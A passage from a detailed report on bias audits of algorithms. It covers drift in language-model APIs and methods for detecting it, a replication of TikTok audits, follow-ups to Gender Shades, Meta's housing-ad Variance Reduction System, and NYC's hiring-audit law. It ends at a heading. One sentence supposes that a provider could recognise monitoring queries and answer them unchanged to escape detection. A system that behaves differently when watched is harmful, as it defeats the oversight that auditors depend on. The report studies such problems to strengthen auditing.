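| Average amount, counting rejections as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

An auditor who chose in 2025 to measure only the amount given to funded founders would have reported in 2026 that the bias had fallen by more than two-thirds, and would have missed that it had moved to the decision whether to invest at all. Facchini measured the two models a year apart, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of time. Whatever the cause, an investment fund that still relied on the 2025 audit would be misinformed.

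### How often providers change a model

Facchini followed a handful of models, while Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Endpoints are the addresses at which companies serve models to paying customers. The researchers sent each one the letter "x" and asked for a single token, or word fragment, along with log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each of several possible tokens. These vary a little between requests, but a lasting shift in their averages means that the model or the system serving it has changed.

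They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay fixed. Of the four companies asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

The monitoring found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but this conflicts only slightly with Facchini's result for GPT-4.1. The endpoints add up to 6.9 years of observation, and by the 3/n formula, finding no changes in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. Chauvin and colleagues also set a high detection threshold to avoid false alarms, and most of the year Facchini studied came after their monitoring ended.

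### Repeating an audit of TikTok

A social media feed changes in more ways than a language model, because new videos arrive all the time and users' tastes change, as does the software. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to reproduce two audits, published in 2022 and 2024, of how TikTok picks videos for its "For You" page. The work took about nine person-months. One team had published incomplete code, and the other's link was broken. TikTok had changed its website, and changed it again during the work. It also banned five of the researchers' automated accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to drop the country from the audit.

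The researchers ran the accounts in pairs. The two accounts in each pair differed in one respect, such as location, how long they watched certain videos, or whether they liked videos or followed creators. Both scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions held about a day apart.

| Question | Earlier audits | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which action shapes the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching a video |
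| Does watching beyond three-quarters of a video matter? | Hardly | Yes, when the account played it four times over |
| How similar are the feeds of two accounts that behave identically? | 35% | 10% |
| How many videos match an account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

Mosnar and colleagues conclude that such findings often hold only for a short time, but their results have other possible explanations. In some of the earlier tests, accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others, which could have hidden the effect of watching. The 2025 results have a similar weakness. Most of the likes and follows were missing from the account data that Mosnar and colleagues requested from TikTok, apparently because the website did not register them. If TikTok's algorithm never received those actions, watching would appear to be the strongest influence however the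 algorithm worked.

The choice of measure also made a large difference. Accounts in different countries had almost nothing in common on a strict comparison of hashtags, but were about 65% similar on a looser one, compared with 80–90% for accounts in the same country. The earlier teams had not published the videos their accounts saw, so nobody can recalculate the old results with the new measures or distinguish a change in the algorithm from a change in the available videos. The study is better evidence that outsiders could not check the earlier findings than that those findings were once true and became outdated. A regulator that ordered a platform to change its algorithm would have the same difficulty confirming the change.

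### Who would have to supply what

Researchers and lawmakers have several remedies to choose from, and each depends on information that someone has to provide.

| Remedy | Who supplies the information | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A new audit every year | The auditee, which opens its system and records | Anything that happens between audits |
| A new audit after each change | The provider, for changes to the model; the auditee, for changes in the people assessed | Changes that nobody announces |
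| Continuous monitoring | Outsiders with ordinary access, for changes to the model; the auditee, for results by group | Whether a change to the model affects fairness |
| A version record in every response | The provider, and the auditee has to store it | Changes in serving that leave the version label alone |
| Audits of whole classes of models | Auditors with ordinary access to many models | The size of the bias in the tool actually in use |

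A fixed interval is the easiest rule to enforce. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Whether that is too long depends on who hosts the model. If changes arrive at random at the average rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, 0.86 a year, an endpoint has about a 42% chance of going a year without one. At Fireworks, the host with the highest rate, 2.2 changes a year, the chance is about 11%. These figures show how widely the risk varies, but they can't tell us how many audits have expired, because real changes cluster on certain endpoints and many would not change an impact ratio.

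Audits can be repeated after specific events, such as a new release, instead of at a fixed interval. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four families of small open-weight models on truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 points expected from sampling error alone, and almost half of the changes were for the worse. The study used short, partly home-made versions of the tests, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Fan and colleagues recommend testing each materially new release and publishing every score with its date and the exact version tested. They say that their data do not support any universal interval.

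Rules of this kind fail if the auditee never hears about the change. Facchini read the public policies and terms of six companies in October 2026. The notice they promised before retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. Mistral and OpenAI had each promised six months and gave three, in the only two cases where Facchini could compare promise and practice. When an employer buys its screening tool from a vendor, the provider's notice goes to the vendor rather than the employer. Only the employer can report the other kind of event, a change in who applies. In the credential example, it would have to notice that the share of women with the credential had fallen.

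Auditors can detect changes to a model without the provider announcing them. The method that Chauvin and colleagues used costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year, but it works only where the provider returns log probabilities, which they could get from only 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only ordinary outputs. The researchers set a model to return its most likely next token and looked for inputs on which two tokens were almost tied, because a tiny change to the model can change which token it returns on these inputs, while on most others the token stays the same. To find such inputs, they sent random ones three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer.

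Such a monitor might have helped in 2025, when faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the cause. But an alarm shows only that something has changed, so someone still has to repeat the audit to find out whether women or older applicants are now worse off. A provider could also learn to recognise the monitoring requests and keep answering them the same way, although it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

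If every response carried a record of the version that produced it, an auditee that kept the records could show which model an audit described. Such records would have closed the gap in Facchini's first wave. Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash on 8 October 2026 and disclosed this in a changelog, but someone reading only the model's answers would not see the disclosure. Version records would reveal a redirect like that one but not every change in serving, since the label on Claude Fable 5.1's responses stayed the same while its measured bias rose. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions will not change, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

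An organisation can avoid both version drift and product drift by running an open-weight model on its own machines, where nothing changes unless the organisation changes it. Renting the same model from a hosting company does not give this protection, because the host can change it, and Chauvin and colleagues detected such changes in hosted models. Davis and colleagues had complete control of the hospital models, but the models' effects on different groups still drifted.

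Facchini's more ambitious proposal is to audit classes of models, on the theory that models trained on similar data share biases that persist after any one model is replaced. The venture-screening results fit this well. Elite founders received more in all 16 runs of the main pitch, across five providers. In October 2026, six models each assessed six different pitches, and the advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The preference for elite graduates lasted longer than most of the models that showed it, though Facchini notes that such a preference is not necessarily unfair.

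Across the 16 runs, the measured advantage of elite founders ranged from a Cohen's d of 0.17 to 0.88, and whether it grew or shrank could depend on the unit. Between Mistral's old model and its successor, the advantage fell from €24,084 to €19,691, a difference small enough to be chance. But Cohen's d rose from 0.23 to 0.51, because the successor's amounts varied much less and the formula divides by that variation. A class audit could tell a regulator that models of this kind tend to favour elite graduates, but it could not give a figure that a particular tool should be held to.

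Other biases have not persisted in the same way. Researchers had found racial and sex gaps in early models on a short task about treating pain, but *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no measurable disparity in open-weight models. The same families of models still show bias in other tasks, such as recruitment. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined stereotypes in characters invented by five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and found that some biases shrank and then came back. Audits of a class of models can therefore go out of date too, and auditors would have to repeat them as new generations appear.

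## Follow-up studies of whether audited problems get fixed

Repeating an audit can also show whether a company fixed what the first audit found. Researchers have rarely done this. The best-known example concerns software that several companies were selling to developers in 2017 for guessing a person's sex from a photograph of their face.

### Five face-analysis companies

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They labelled each portrait by sex and skin type and ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Each product misclassified the sex of fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, points out that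 the disparities were larger when the researchers considered sex and skin type together than when they considered either alone.

In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three companies' updated products. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports the results.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
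|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Face analysis was improving quickly at the time, so the three companies' error rates might have fallen without an audit. However, Amazon and Kairos sold to the same market, and in August 2018 their products still failed about as often as the other three companies' products had at first. Both could also have learned what was wrong from *Gender Shades*, but the obvious difference is that the paper had not named them.

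Amazon and Kairos have no earlier figures, so they might have been improving too, from a worse start. This is hard to believe for Amazon. IBM improved the least of the three named companies, by 17.7 percentage points. To have improved as much, Amazon's product would have had to start with an error rate of 49%, and random guessing gives 50%. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, which is possible.

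With only five companies, the three named ones would have had the three lowest error rates by chance one time in ten, even if naming had no effect. They were not chosen at random, and they may have differed from Amazon and Kairos in some way that made them quicker to update. The companies also knew what the test looked like, so a product tuned to well-lit official portraits could do well on the retest and still fail on photographs from a phone or a security camera.

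*Saving Face* (2020), which Raji and Buolamwini co-wrote with other researchers, tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on several tasks. Amazon had by then released a new version in response to the 2019 paper. Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited for guessing sex, had notably larger gaps between groups on that task than Microsoft or Amazon. This fits the earlier pattern but adds only one company. Amazon's and Microsoft's products did best on guessing sex, the task that auditors had publicised. The companies may have repaired only what the audits measured, though choosing between two answers is also easier than guessing someone's age or name.

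The repair was unusually easy. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, attributes the original failure to unbalanced training data and to the way companies evaluated their products. A vendor can change both without anyone's permission, and because these products run on the vendor's servers, one update reaches every customer. The repair also improved the products, as the three named companies cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

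IBM, Amazon and Microsoft later restricted or withdrew these products for reasons that had little to do with error rates. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM told the US Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed its use, and in 2022 it announced it would retire the features that inferred sex, age and emotion. The audits had helped make face analysis controversial, but the timing suggests the protests mattered more to the decisions of 2020.

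### How often audits lead to change

*Gender Shades* is famous partly because companies responded to it. Birhane and colleagues looked for consequences across the field, in 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022 and in the work of selected journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. They counted any change to the system, the auditee or the surrounding institutions that followed directly from an audit and was documented in the audit report or a news story. Their definition was deliberately broad and included media coverage of a neglected harm. Even so, they describe real consequences, such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule, as fairly uncommon. They give no percentage because the outcome of most academic audits was unclear.

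| Auditors | Examples of what followed |
|---|---|
| Academics | Better face-analysis products; the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset for training image models |
| Journalists | The end of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients |
| Campaign groups | A court order in Idaho against cuts to disability support that an algorithm had determined |
| Law firms | The UK's abandonment of an exam-grading algorithm and a visa-sorting tool, after work by the non-profit firm Foxglove |
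| Regulators | A £12.7 million fine for TikTok over its use of children's data |
| Consultants | Mostly unclear or unpublished |

Birhane and colleagues conclude that journalists' audits had the most impact, but their method favours that result. They searched several academic conferences systematically and so included many papers that hardly anyone noticed, whereas for journalism they examined ProPublica and The Markup, chosen as two of the most prominent outlets. A typical news investigation may achieve no more than a typical academic paper. Some of the successes also came from lawsuits, where it is hard to tell how much the audit evidence contributed.

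The successful audits in the review by Birhane and colleagues usually named a specific target and made a specific demand. The auditors worked with the people affected or on their behalf, and chose carefully which harm to investigate and how to publicise the result. Birhane and colleagues found that these choices mattered more than the technical details of the test, whether the auditor was an insider, or whether the audit came before or after deployment. However, they did not test these features statistically. Experienced campaigners may also choose cases they expect to win, which would make their methods look more effective than they are.

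Academic auditors seem to pay less attention to these matters. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of the word "bias" and 14% mentioned "accountability". ORCAA's audit of HireVue demanded little, and critics thought it too general to support any particular demand. HireVue did say it would stop using facial analysis, but only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

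Auditors who want to do more than measure have little software to help them. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations who carry out audits or build audit tools. They also catalogued 390 tools (software, checklists, guides and databases) and sorted them by stage of the audit.

| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Finding harms to investigate | 45 |
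| Choosing and managing standards | 194 |
| Getting access to proprietary systems and data | 13 |
| Collecting data | 43 |
| Analysing performance | 126 |
| Communicating results | 2 |
| Advocating for change | 14 |

Some tools serve more than one stage, so the counts add up to more than 390. At most 16 of the 390 tools, or about 4%, are for communicating results or pressing for change. Google's FACETS, the example given for communication, draws charts of datasets. The advocacy tools include the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which helps people organise against harmful systems for deciding public benefits.

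These figures probably exaggerate the shortage, because campaigners can use email, press offices and lawyers, which a catalogue of audit tools would not list. But some auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they had to adapt existing tools or build their own, and that they struggled to get good data and apply consistent standards. The catalogue also has no category for tracking whether an auditee made the changes it promised. An auditor could reuse the original test for this if someone pays for a second audit and the system is still available.

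### Facebook's housing advertisements

The fullest record of an attempt to fix an audited system concerns Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta. Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an ad, and Facebook's software then decides which of those people see it. The advertisers' choices attracted attention first. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that housing advertisers could exclude African Americans from their audience, and it kept finding problems over the following years while Facebook promised to fix them.

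In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through Optimization* that the second stage could discriminate too. Using only the access any advertiser has, they bought job and housing ads with neutral targeting and compared who saw them. In the most extreme cases, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for lumber industry jobs reached one that was 90% male. Because the ads had the same eligible audience, the researchers could attribute the difference to Facebook's software, which predicted who would respond to each ad.

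Facebook's first attempt to remove bias from its ad targeting failed. Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a campaign group, it restricted the tools available to housing advertisers. One tool had let them reach people who resembled their existing customers. Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audience, which did not use sex or age directly. Sapiezynski and colleagues audited both versions and found that the bias persisted, which can happen when the remaining data still reveal a person's sex.

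Meanwhile, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had opened its own complaint. It investigated, charged Facebook with discrimination and referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued on 21 June 2022. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the lawsuit alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. The court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act and about half a minute of the company's revenue that year. The settlement also required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a system to deliver those ads more evenly.

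Meta called this the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. It compares the people who see an ad with the people who were eligible to see it. The unit is the impression, meaning one showing of an ad to one person. Suppose men and women in the eligible audience have recently received equal numbers of impressions from all advertisers, but men receive only 40% of the impressions of a particular housing ad:

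- eligible shares: 0.5 men, 0.5 women
- delivered shares: 0.4 men, 0.6 women
- variance: ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%

In other words, 10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men for the shares to match. ("Variance" has a different meaning in statistics.) Meta sells each impression by automated auction and bids on the advertiser's behalf. When an ad's variance is too high, VRS raises or lowers these bids to shift delivery towards the group that has seen too little of the ad. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates it from surname and postcode.

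In January 2023 the parties agreed on how many ads had to meet each threshold. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's results every four months. This table, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions between May and August 2024.

| Measure | Required share of ads | Share reported by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
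| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated every share and got exactly the same figures as Meta. But it used totals for each ad that Meta had supplied, so it could confirm the calculation but had little means of checking the totals. Guidehouse also created artificial data to test how Meta sampled users and estimated race. It found that the results were sensitive to the probability Meta required before assigning someone to a racial group, and judged Meta's choice of 50% to be reasonable.

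Guidehouse's review of Meta was a second-party audit, since Meta proposed and paid the firm, although the Justice Department calls it an "independent, third-party reviewer". The department had to consent to the choice, and its announcement, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, said that Meta must provide any information needed to verify compliance and that the court would settle disputes. Hired auditors rarely have a court to enforce their access to information. But the terms of the review covered only whether Meta had met the agreed targets, not whether meeting them helped anyone find a home.

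### Testing the repair from outside

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) investigated what the reviewer had not by running each ad twice, once with VRS and once without. They could not use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, and declaring an ad as housing turns VRS on. They instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and declared one copy of each to be a housing ad.

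The researchers ran 36 such pairs, spending $20 on each ad over 24 hours. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter register, which records race, and balanced them by race and sex. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, so the researchers arranged the audiences to let them infer race from location.

VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs of ads used to measure it. Variance by sex had less room to fall, since it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs. The evidence for the effect on race is partly circular. Meta does not publish the racial makeup of the eligible audience, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the results of the ads with VRS turned on. Those ads would be close to their own average even if VRS was steering delivery toward the wrong racial mix. But ads for very different products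 all ended up with a similar mix, which is good evidence that VRS makes delivery more even.

VRS also reduced the ads' reach. For the same budget, the VRS copies reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both of the groups compared saw less of the ad. Part of the loss could come from some other difference in how Meta treats declared housing ads. Either way, an advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people with a declared housing ad.

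A change to a system can close the gap between two groups by making the better-off group worse off, which Imana and colleagues call "leveling down". This can happen with any measure that compares groups. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.7. The employer could pass the four-fifths rule by selecting 40 women instead of 35, or by selecting 43 men instead of 50, which raises the ratio to 0.81. An auditor who reported only the ratio would count both changes as fixes, although no more women are selected under the second.

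Meta could also meet the settlement's targets in other ways that fix little. The targets are based on impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance by sex if the eligible audience were half men and half women. The targets also count every ad equally, however many impressions it gets. Imana and colleagues looked at 32,867 political ads, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet a target of 81% of ads while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers show that the terms allow this, but have no evidence that Meta does it. They recommend setting separate targets for small and large ads, and measuring how many people in each group see an ad.

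The higher cost was avoidable. The researchers split the same $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Advertisers usually lack the data to split their budgets this way, but Meta could use the estimates of race it already makes for VRS.

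### Why auditees act

Publicity seems to have been enough to make face-analysis companies act within months, while Facebook was still promising repairs years after ProPublica's first report. One likely reason is that better face analysis improves the product, while more even ad delivery hurts Facebook's business, because its software favours the people it expects to respond to an ad and advertisers pay for those responses. A company has more reason to fix a problem when it doesn't have to give something up, which may also be why the developer of a biased health-care risk algorithm was willing to work on a correction with the researchers who had exposed the bias.

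Publicity may put pressure on companies partly through their customers. A developer choosing between Microsoft and IBM in 2018 could compare their error rates in the published results. Neither face-analysis study recorded sales, so the effect on customers' choices is unknown. Facebook's advertisers had less basis to complain because, according to Imana and colleagues, Meta does not tell them how VRS changes their bids or what it costs them.

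There is better evidence that legal obligation matters. Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets, so Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad under each category and compared the audiences.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of its audience who were Black |
|---|---|
| Housing, with binding targets | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit, with voluntary use of VRS | 55–60% |
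| No special category, without VRS | 60–65% |

With the same ad and company each time, VRS changed the audience substantially where Meta had binding targets but had little effect where it did not. The comparison used one ad and three audiences, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger test. Still, it shows why an auditor should retest a voluntary repair rather than assume that it works as well as the compulsory one.

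A lawsuit needs a law that prohibits what the audit found. The Fair Housing Act gave the Justice Department a case against Meta, whereas no law required a face-analysis product to be equally accurate for everyone. Litigation is also slow. Almost six years passed between ProPublica's first report and the settlement, during which Meta's system changed repeatedly. The court's oversight was set to end on 27 June 2026. Outsiders can still buy test ads after that date, but they cannot make Meta meet a target.

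Regulators can sometimes order a fix without going to court. Some laws at least require a response. In the European Union, for example, large online platforms must respond to their auditors' recommendations. Other public bodies can only make recommendations and check later what was done.

### Counting recommendations in New York

The office of one such official, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, audited how New York City governed its agencies' use of AI between January 2019 and November 2022. The sample included the police department and the agency responsible for child protection. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reported that the auditors found the city had no effective framework for governing AI. They examined the city's rules and procedures but did not test any particular algorithm, so this was not an algorithmic audit in the strict sense. It is still useful here because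 the same office later followed up on its findings.

The follow-up report appeared on 27 August 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the auditors rated all three of their recommendations "partially implemented". They had recommended that the city adopt a unified framework for AI, identify gaps in its policies and put policies in place to close them. In three years, the city had acted on all three recommendations but fully carried out none, so its record depends on whether partial implementation counts.

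City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks. It still had no complete list of the AI tools its agencies used and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had not finished its requirements for approving tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. The city had mostly produced documents and meetings, and still lacked many of the measures that would reveal a faulty tool.

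Agencies also chose what to report, and some of the risk assessments were voluntary. The city's technology office responded that its latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Without a complete list, nobody can tell whether that reflects better reporting, greater use of algorithms or both.

The auditors were checking whether the city had adopted procedures, so even a perfect result would not have shown that its algorithms treated people fairly. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which the City Council has required the city to create, may eventually test the tools. The office is supposed to evaluate the risks of agencies' algorithms and set up a process for public complaints. It was due by June 2026. That summer, City Hall told City & State that the budget included six positions for the office, but had announced nothing further about its work.

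## Records of required audits of hiring tools and forensic DNA software

In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. When it took effect on 5 July 2023, the city was still working out how to check its own agencies' algorithms. The law requires employers to have their hiring software audited and to publish the results, so researchers have been able to compare dozens of these audits.

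### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's AI hiring law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules define that phrase to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Whether an employer needs an audit can therefore depend on how it uses the product. For example, the tool falls outside the law if a recruiter gives its score and the interview equal weight.

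Employers must have an independent auditor test each covered tool every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability. These ratios compare groups' selection rates if the tool selects people, or their scoring rates if it scores them. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who scored above the median for the whole sample. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

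The median is an easy cut-off to standardise, but an employer with many applicants will interview fewer than half of them. Its own cut-off will therefore be higher, and the impact ratio there may be much lower than the published one.

The employer posts a summary of the audit on its website and tells candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law requires one. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, does not collect the reports in one public place.

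Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require employers to fix a tool whose ratio is low. DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says they must "ensure a bias audit was done and provide required notices". An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 has complied and can keep using the tool, although the figure could help someone sue under discrimination law. The law instead relies on applicants to read the published reports and avoid unfair employers, which is supposed to push employers to buy fairer tools.

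### Looking for the reports

This can work only if applicants can find the reports. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and search for them in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

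The students may have found no report from an employer for several reasons, only some of which are breaches of the law, so these figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke it. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had the audit done without publishing the result, posted the report somewhere the students did not look, or sent its notices by email or post. Nobody outside the company can tell which reason applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could count the employers that had published something but could not determine how many were required to.

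The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law had changed that employer's behaviour without producing a report.

Employers with bad results have a reason to withhold them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for failing to publish at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published low ratio would be evidence in it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Yet several auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market fail this rule, and that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began,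 and did not respond when the researchers asked about it. Together, these findings are good evidence that some employers withhold bad results, but they do not show how many.

### What the auditors said

Those auditors' accounts come from a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), which interviewed 16 people in the second half of 2023 who worked on or around these audits. Most approved of the law's aims but did not think it very effective. Those who had followed its drafting said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool.

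The calculation is simple, but auditors often had trouble getting the data for it. The vendor usually holds the data, but the law places duties only on the employer, so the vendor does not have to share them. Non-disclosure agreements between the two sometimes prevented auditors from accessing the data. The city gave little guidance on which records to use, and one auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

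Some clients had no data on sex or race. One assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up half the US population. If a company assigns sex to its applicants at random, both groups will show nearly the same selection rate, however biased the tool is. Some auditors guessed applicants' race from their names, although the city's rules forbid it. A few clients argued that a company that did not record ethnicity could not be discriminating on that basis.

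The people interviewed also disagreed about who counted as independent. Some early audits came from another department of the same employer, which makes them first-party audits. Some auditors sold the audit together with advice on fixing the tool, while others thought giving advice disqualified them. The employer usually chooses and pays the auditor, and experiments in other industries have measured how much that affects audits.

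Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that the work had led companies to document their systems properly for the first time and to let more staff question how the companies used AI. One saw the law as a flawed but necessary first attempt. The auditors had reason to be positive about these services because they sell them, but they were also frank about the law's faults.

### What the published audits contain

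More audit reports had been published by November 2024. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for reports from the law's first 16 months. They found 44, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one kind of job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published a report.

| What the researchers found | How often | Why it matters |
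|---|---|---|
| Some applicants' sex or race was unknown | 83% of audits | The ratios leave these people out |
| No date on which the employer first used the tool, which the law requires | 86% of audits | Nobody can tell whether the audit came first |
| No clear statement of the job | 62% of audits | Results for different jobs are hard to compare |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits | The auditor did not compare every group with the most selected one |
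| Test data instead of records of real applicants | 16% of reports | The results may have nothing to do with the tool's use |

An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible under the law's definition, because the denominator is the selection rate of the most selected group. Auditors had read the rule differently, for example by leaving very small groups out of the comparison. Some reports also contained plain mistakes, such as a selection rate that did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

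The law allows test data when an employer has too few real records. In one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same result, so such an audit will nearly always make the tool look fair, and it cannot show how the tool scores real people. In another case, the test data gave exactly equal selection rates for every group.

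When an audit uses real records, the auditor can pool data from many employers that use the same tool, and readers usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted reports on HireVue tools that appeared to contain results from the same analyses. This may have been legal, but pooling can hide differences between employers, which set their own cut-offs and attract different applicants. A pooled ratio of 0.95 could include one employer at 0.7 and others close to 1.

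Employers or auditors also often erased old reports by posting the new year's report at the same web address. The researchers saved copies as they went, but had to drop one report that vanished before they had preserved it properly. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, they could match only 13 with a report for 2024. The reports rarely gave a version number, so even where both years' reports survived, a change in the ratios could have come from new software, new applicants or a different choice of data. A result can also go out of date well before the year is up.

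Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier count by Wright and colleagues, who found that 9 of 386 individual ratios were below 0.8. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 9 in 386 ratios fall below 0.8 at random, a report with 30 ratios has about an even chance of containing at least one such ratio.

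All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the white applicants' rate. The rest showed no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance, since the four-fifths rule gives many false alarms in small groups.

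Vendors and auditors still drew broad conclusions from these reports. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Another company's audit used only test data and presented every result in green, for "clear". One auditor marked tools as having "passed" its standards even when most applicants' sex or race was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

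### Applicants whose sex nobody knows

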